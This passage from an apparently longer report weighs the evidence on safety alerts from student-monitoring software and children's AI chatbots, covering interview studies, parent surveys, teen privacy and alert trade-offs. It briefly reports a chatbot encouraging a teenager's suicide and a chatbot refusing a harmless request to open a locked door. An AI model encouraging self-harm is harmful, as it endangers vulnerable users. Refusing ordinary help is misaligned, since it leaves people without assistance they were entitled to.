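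The company's strongest evidence is *A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends*, which compares 65 counties that kept using the product with 1,236 others. Suicide rates had been similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4 percent lower in the counties with the software. The similar starting point makes the result more credible. However, the counties were not randomly assigned, and those that kept paying for monitoring may also have hired counsellors or recovered faster from the pandemic. The study says it provides limited evidence that the software caused the difference.

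A convincing trial would randomly choose which districts get the software this year and which get it later. If the software reduced deaths by 26 percent, a trial would need to follow about four million students for a year to detect the effect from deaths alone, with half of them in districts still waiting. Gaggle already monitors more students than that, but few companies would agree to make so many customers wait. A smaller trial could count hospital visits for self-harm and students who start treatment.

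Such a trial would test the whole service, including the counsellors who answer the alerts. To test the alerts themselves, clinicians would have to interview both flagged and unflagged students. According to the RAND researchers, no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they were at risk, or measured how many at-risk students the software missed.

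## What parents and teachers say they want from alerts

In recent interviews about children and AI, many parents asked for alerts, and teachers asked for flags so they wouldn't have to read every conversation. The interviewers showed them sample conversations, described a hypothetical product, or let them build a chatbot, so none of them was responding to a real alert. Their answers are good evidence of what parents and teachers value, but weaker evidence of which alerts they would still read after a year.

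### Twelve conversations that might worry a parent

For *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots*, Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 American parents of children aged 6 to 18. Each parent saw up to 12 short, AI-generated exchanges between a child and a chatbot. In one, a child asked how to start a small fire in a bedroom without getting caught. In another, the child wrote only "I love you." Parents said whether each exchange worried them and whether they would want to know about it.

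The child's message often worried parents more than the chatbot's reply. Twenty parents thought some messages could signal harmful intentions, however the chatbot replied. One parent who read a request for a "really mean roast" to use at school wanted to know what was going on in the child's mind. Thirteen parents complained that the chatbot missed what the child meant, for instance by refusing to help open a door without a key when the child might simply have been locked out.

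When asked how they wanted to find out about such exchanges, 20 parents mentioned alerts about flagged activity, 13 wanted full transcripts to read afterwards, and eight wanted summaries, with some wanting more than one. Parents of younger children asked for transcripts more often, while parents of teenagers tended to prefer alerts. Each parent tended to want the same kind of information whatever the exchange was about. A company could therefore set the amount of detail by the child's age when a family signs up, and let parents change it later, instead of asking them to choose settings for each topic.

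Probably none of the 12 exchanges would lead to a parent alert under OpenAI's published policy, so parents who link their accounts to hear about exchanges like these would be alerted to much less than they expected.

The interviews may make parents sound keener on alerts than they would be in daily life. Driscoll and colleagues chose exchanges that had divided four other parents, and they acknowledge that the examples may have steered people towards particular concerns. Only 11 of the 21 parents whose child had used a chatbot reported monitoring or adjusting that use. Some of the other ten may have lacked a suitable tool, since most chatbot controls only determined whether and when a child could use the product. Still, parents who have never looked at a child's chats seem unlikely to read transcripts for long. If a teenager sent 100 messages a week and got 150-word replies, the week's transcripts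 would contain at least 15,000 words, which would take about an hour to read.

### Single events or patterns

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* reports interviews with eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. Participants read excerpts from real conversations on Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. Young people aged 13 to 21 had donated the conversations.

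Parents tended to judge a conversation by a single event, such as one mention of suicide or some flirting, while the experts looked for repetition and escalation. Many parents wanted alerts about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters as well as crises, and one wanted to know about "even the most minor conversation". Most experts would have alerted parents only to a crisis, such as suicidal thoughts or repeated self-harm. In less serious cases, they preferred that the chatbot suggest a helpline or encourage the teenager to talk to an adult. They pointed out that some parents would overreact, and one expert would have involved parents only as a last resort.

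The experts disagreed about how to respond to a single mention of suicide. One would have reported it straight away, as a counsellor would. Another would have first offered a hotline if the mention was fleeting, and told the parents if it became a pattern. The researchers suggest that detectors may need to look for both single events and patterns. That seems right, because an alert about a plan for suicide tonight can't wait for a second message, while a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot is only visible over weeks.

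It is hard to say whether the experts or the parents are right about the rest. The experts' fear that alerts would damage trust is a professional judgement that the study did not test. Parents know their own children, but they asked for more alerts without seeing the drawbacks. In the earlier example, a detector for one kind of danger sends a parent about one false alert every two years. Six such detectors, each covering a different subject, would send about three false alerts a year. A parent who had asked for all six might stop believing any of them within two years.

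Parents and experts agreed that an alert should explain the context and help the parent start a conversation, rather than be a raw transcript. In Driscoll and colleagues' study, 13 of the 24 parents answered differently. The children's ages may explain the difference, because parents in that study had children as young as six, while the donated conversations came from teenagers and young adults.

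One expert suggested adding a risk level to each alert, with advice on how to discuss the problem. A parent imagined colour codes, such as "code purple". Codes might work for a school reviewer who sees them every week, but a parent who gets an alert every few years won't remember what purple means. Plain words such as "she has described a plan" would be clearer. A low risk level could also do harm, because students in the graded-alarm experiment ignored almost all of the weakest alerts.

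### A helper that needs watching

Parents of younger children face a different problem, because having to supervise an AI helper cancels out much of the help it gives. In *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play*, Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues (2026) asked ten American parents about an imaginary AI system that would join in children's make-believe games. Seven thought it could make parenting less tiring, for example by keeping a child busy while they got something done. But parents also expected to set it up, watch over it and step in when it went wrong.

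Some parents asked for alerts. One wanted to know if the child left the agreed story and started an open conversation with the AI, or showed negative or "overwhelmingly positive" feelings. A five-year-old who gets excited by a story could trigger such an alert most afternoons. Parents also expected regular summaries of their children's play.

Oh and colleagues warn that too many alerts, or long records of conversations, could overwhelm parents and make them miss important warnings. No parents reported this, and the study could not test it. It does fit the hospital records, in which clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more per visit. The researchers recommend short summaries that explain what happened and what parents can do about it.

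The sample was small and unusually well educated. Nine of the ten parents had graduate or professional degrees. The interviewers also mentioned parental controls when they introduced the idea, which may have prompted some of the requests. Half of the parents were generally against giving their children such a system, so better alerts would not have resolved their objections.

### What teachers wanted to see

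Riahi and colleagues held focus groups with 27 teachers who had just spent about an hour building and testing classroom chatbots, and asked them about a possible dashboard. The teachers wanted to see who was struggling, who was ahead and who had drifted off task. One said that a flag would be "our go-to", because it would save checking every student. The teachers preferred a summary, with the option to open a student's history when something needed attention.

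The researchers call these findings exploratory, and the teachers were mostly thinking about learning. A teacher who wants an alert when a student is stuck on fractions may not want to be the first person to read about a student's self-harm.

Teachers, who may have a hundred students each, wanted flags so that they could read less, whereas many parents, with one or two children to worry about, wanted transcripts as well as alerts. The teachers' preferred order, from flag to summary to full record, could also suit parents, but the full record would expose far more of a teenager's private life at home than in a lesson. One teacher cautioned that even in class, parents might not want school staff watching their children "at all times".

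### What families report doing

Surveys suggest that many parents who worry about technology don't use the tools they already have. In 2024, the National PTA, an American association of parents and teachers, surveyed 1,415 parents of schoolchildren. Fewer than three in ten said they used parental controls and monitoring software (Prothero, 2025, *ChatGPT Will Soon Have Parental Controls*). The association's president, Johnson, said parents found the controls too complicated.

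The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports higher figures. About half of parents used controls on tablets, 47 percent on smartphones and 35 percent on game consoles. The nationally representative survey covered 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. The two surveys' results may not conflict, because a parent who has only blocked purchases on a tablet might count as using controls in one survey but not the other. Both surveys relied on parents' reports of their own behaviour, which some may have exaggerated.

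National PTA (2024) also reports that parents monitor their children much less by high school, just as the children spend more time online. Chatbot companies therefore offer alerts to many parents who have already cut back on monitoring. Alerts could suit these parents because, after signing up, they don't have to do anything until an alert arrives. But few parents in the Washington trial signed up when enrolment wasn't automatic.

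About seven in ten parents in the PTA survey said they were most likely to ask their child's school for guidance on online safety. So a school may hear about a chatbot alert from a frightened parent without having received anything from the company. OpenAI and Meta could prepare schools by sending counsellors a page on what their alerts mean and how often they are wrong.

Attitudes to monitoring by schools are more divided. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group, has surveyed teachers, parents and students about it for years. In its *Hidden Harms* (2022), 89 percent of teachers said their school used monitoring software. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reported that 61 percent of parents and 57 percent of teachers agreed that monitoring could cause students long-term harm in some circumstances.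 Education Week (2023) reported that the number of worried parents and high-school students was growing.

The group's latest report, *Hand in hand*, covers the 2024–25 school year and concludes that monitoring is still ubiquitous and still harms students. It draws on nationally representative surveys of 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 high-school students, according to the announcement *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools*. The group campaigns on privacy, so its conclusions may be harsher than the survey answers justify.

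Its main complaint in 2022 was that monitoring introduced for safety ends up being used for discipline. If parents share that view, they may care as much about who receives an alert as about what it contains. A mother might be grateful that a counsellor read her son's message but furious that it also went to the deputy principal in charge of suspensions.

### What teenagers do when adults may find out

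Researchers do not seem to have measured whether teenagers tell a chatbot less once they know it can alert their parents. None of the four interview studies included teenagers, so the best available evidence is indirect.

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* cites a 2018 study by Ghosh and colleagues of children's reviews of parental control apps. In the study, 76 percent of the reviews gave one star, and children described damage to their relationship with their parents. Children who don't mind an app rarely review it, and these apps often restricted or tracked much more than a rare alert would. The paper also cites a 2014 study in which parents thought nothing digital should be exempt from monitoring, while teenagers strongly defended the privacy of their text messages.

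*What Parents Can See* (2026) compares what parents and teenagers write about AI companions on Reddit. Teenagers mentioned benefits more often than parents did, most often emotional support. Some worried that chat logs could become public, or noted that a chatbot used as a therapist offers no clinical confidentiality. Both groups, however, discussed privacy less than any other risk. People who post on Reddit aren't typical, and a teenager may not think about privacy until a parent asks about a chat.

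One parent on the site had read a daughter's chat history and found a chatbot encouraging suicide. Current alerts focus on what the teenager writes, so they might miss a dangerous reply to a harmless-looking message. This is a good reason to let somebody check the chatbot's replies, though a trained reviewer could do that without giving parents the transcript.

The teenagers most likely to need an alert may also be the hardest to help through their parents. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that adolescents with poorer relationships and more distress may be more drawn to chatbots that talk like a friend. The study doesn't establish whether distress makes these chatbots attractive, the chatbots worsen distress, or something else causes both. A teenager who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't talk to their family could feel betrayed if it emailed their family an alert.

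If such teenagers stop writing about the danger they're in, even an excellent detector can't find them. Suppose a third of the 150 teenagers in danger in the earlier example stopped after learning about the alerts. The detector would still catch 90 of the remaining 100, so the company would see the same detection rate. But 60 teenagers in danger would go unnoticed instead of 15, including the 50 who stopped writing about it. Only about 8 percent of alerts would be true, down from 12, because safe teenagers would trigger as many false alerts as before.

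The loss would be smaller if some of those teenagers talked to a friend or an aunt instead. A few might write more because they want an adult to know, like the student near Seattle who used Gaggle to reach a member of staff. A company could learn more by testing different explanations of alerts with teenagers. It could give everyone the full facts when they link accounts, then randomly vary later reminders. Some teenagers would read only that parents may receive safety alerts. Others would also read that parents never see the chats and that a trained person checks each concern first. Fewer messages about distress in one group could mean that those teenagers felt better or were hiding it, so the company would also need an anonymous survey.

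Two proposals from the interview studies might make silence less likely. Participants in *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* suggested that after a difficult conversation, the chatbot could invite the teenager to share part of it with a trusted adult. In less urgent cases, this would give the teenager the first chance to speak. Driscoll and colleagues propose letting parents see more when there is a serious concern, but say the system should tell the child and end the extra access once the concern has passed.

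### Few, detailed, private and complete

Taken together, these wishes describe an alert system that rarely interrupts, explains each problem fully, protects the child's privacy and misses no child in danger. No system can do all of that, but only some of the wishes conflict:

| Wishes | Do they conflict? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Few and complete | Yes, because a stricter threshold misses more children | A more accurate detector |
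| Detailed and private | Yes, if detail means the child's own words | The time, the type of danger and a reviewer's judgement |
| Detailed and complete | Mostly for schools, where one person has to read many alerts | A short summary with the evidence behind a link |
| Private and complete | It depends on who reads the chats | Strict limits on what the company keeps and shares |
| Few and detailed | No, because people have more time for each alert | |
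| Few and private | No, because parents learn less about the child | |

A system that looks for every sign of danger has to scan every conversation, so teenagers have little privacy from the company. Giving them privacy from their parents can help the system catch more signs of danger, if teenagers keep writing because they trust that their parents won't see ordinary chats.

Parents may not have accepted the first half of that bargain. In two 2026 polls of 3,055 parents altogether, 86 percent wanted to ban technology companies from harvesting children's data, according to the National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026). The published question does not mention safety alerts, and few people would say they support "harvesting". Many parents would probably let a company scan chats for danger if it used the chats for nothing else. But parents who also want full transcripts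 need the company to store everything their child writes.

The conflict between wanting few alerts and wanting alerts about everything is harder to reduce. Parents in these interviews could ask for alerts about everything without facing this conflict, because nobody told them how many would be false. Using the numbers from the earlier example, researchers could survey parents on whether they would prefer a system that sends them a false alert about every two years and misses one in ten teenagers in danger, or one that sends a false alert about every 19 years and misses three in ten.
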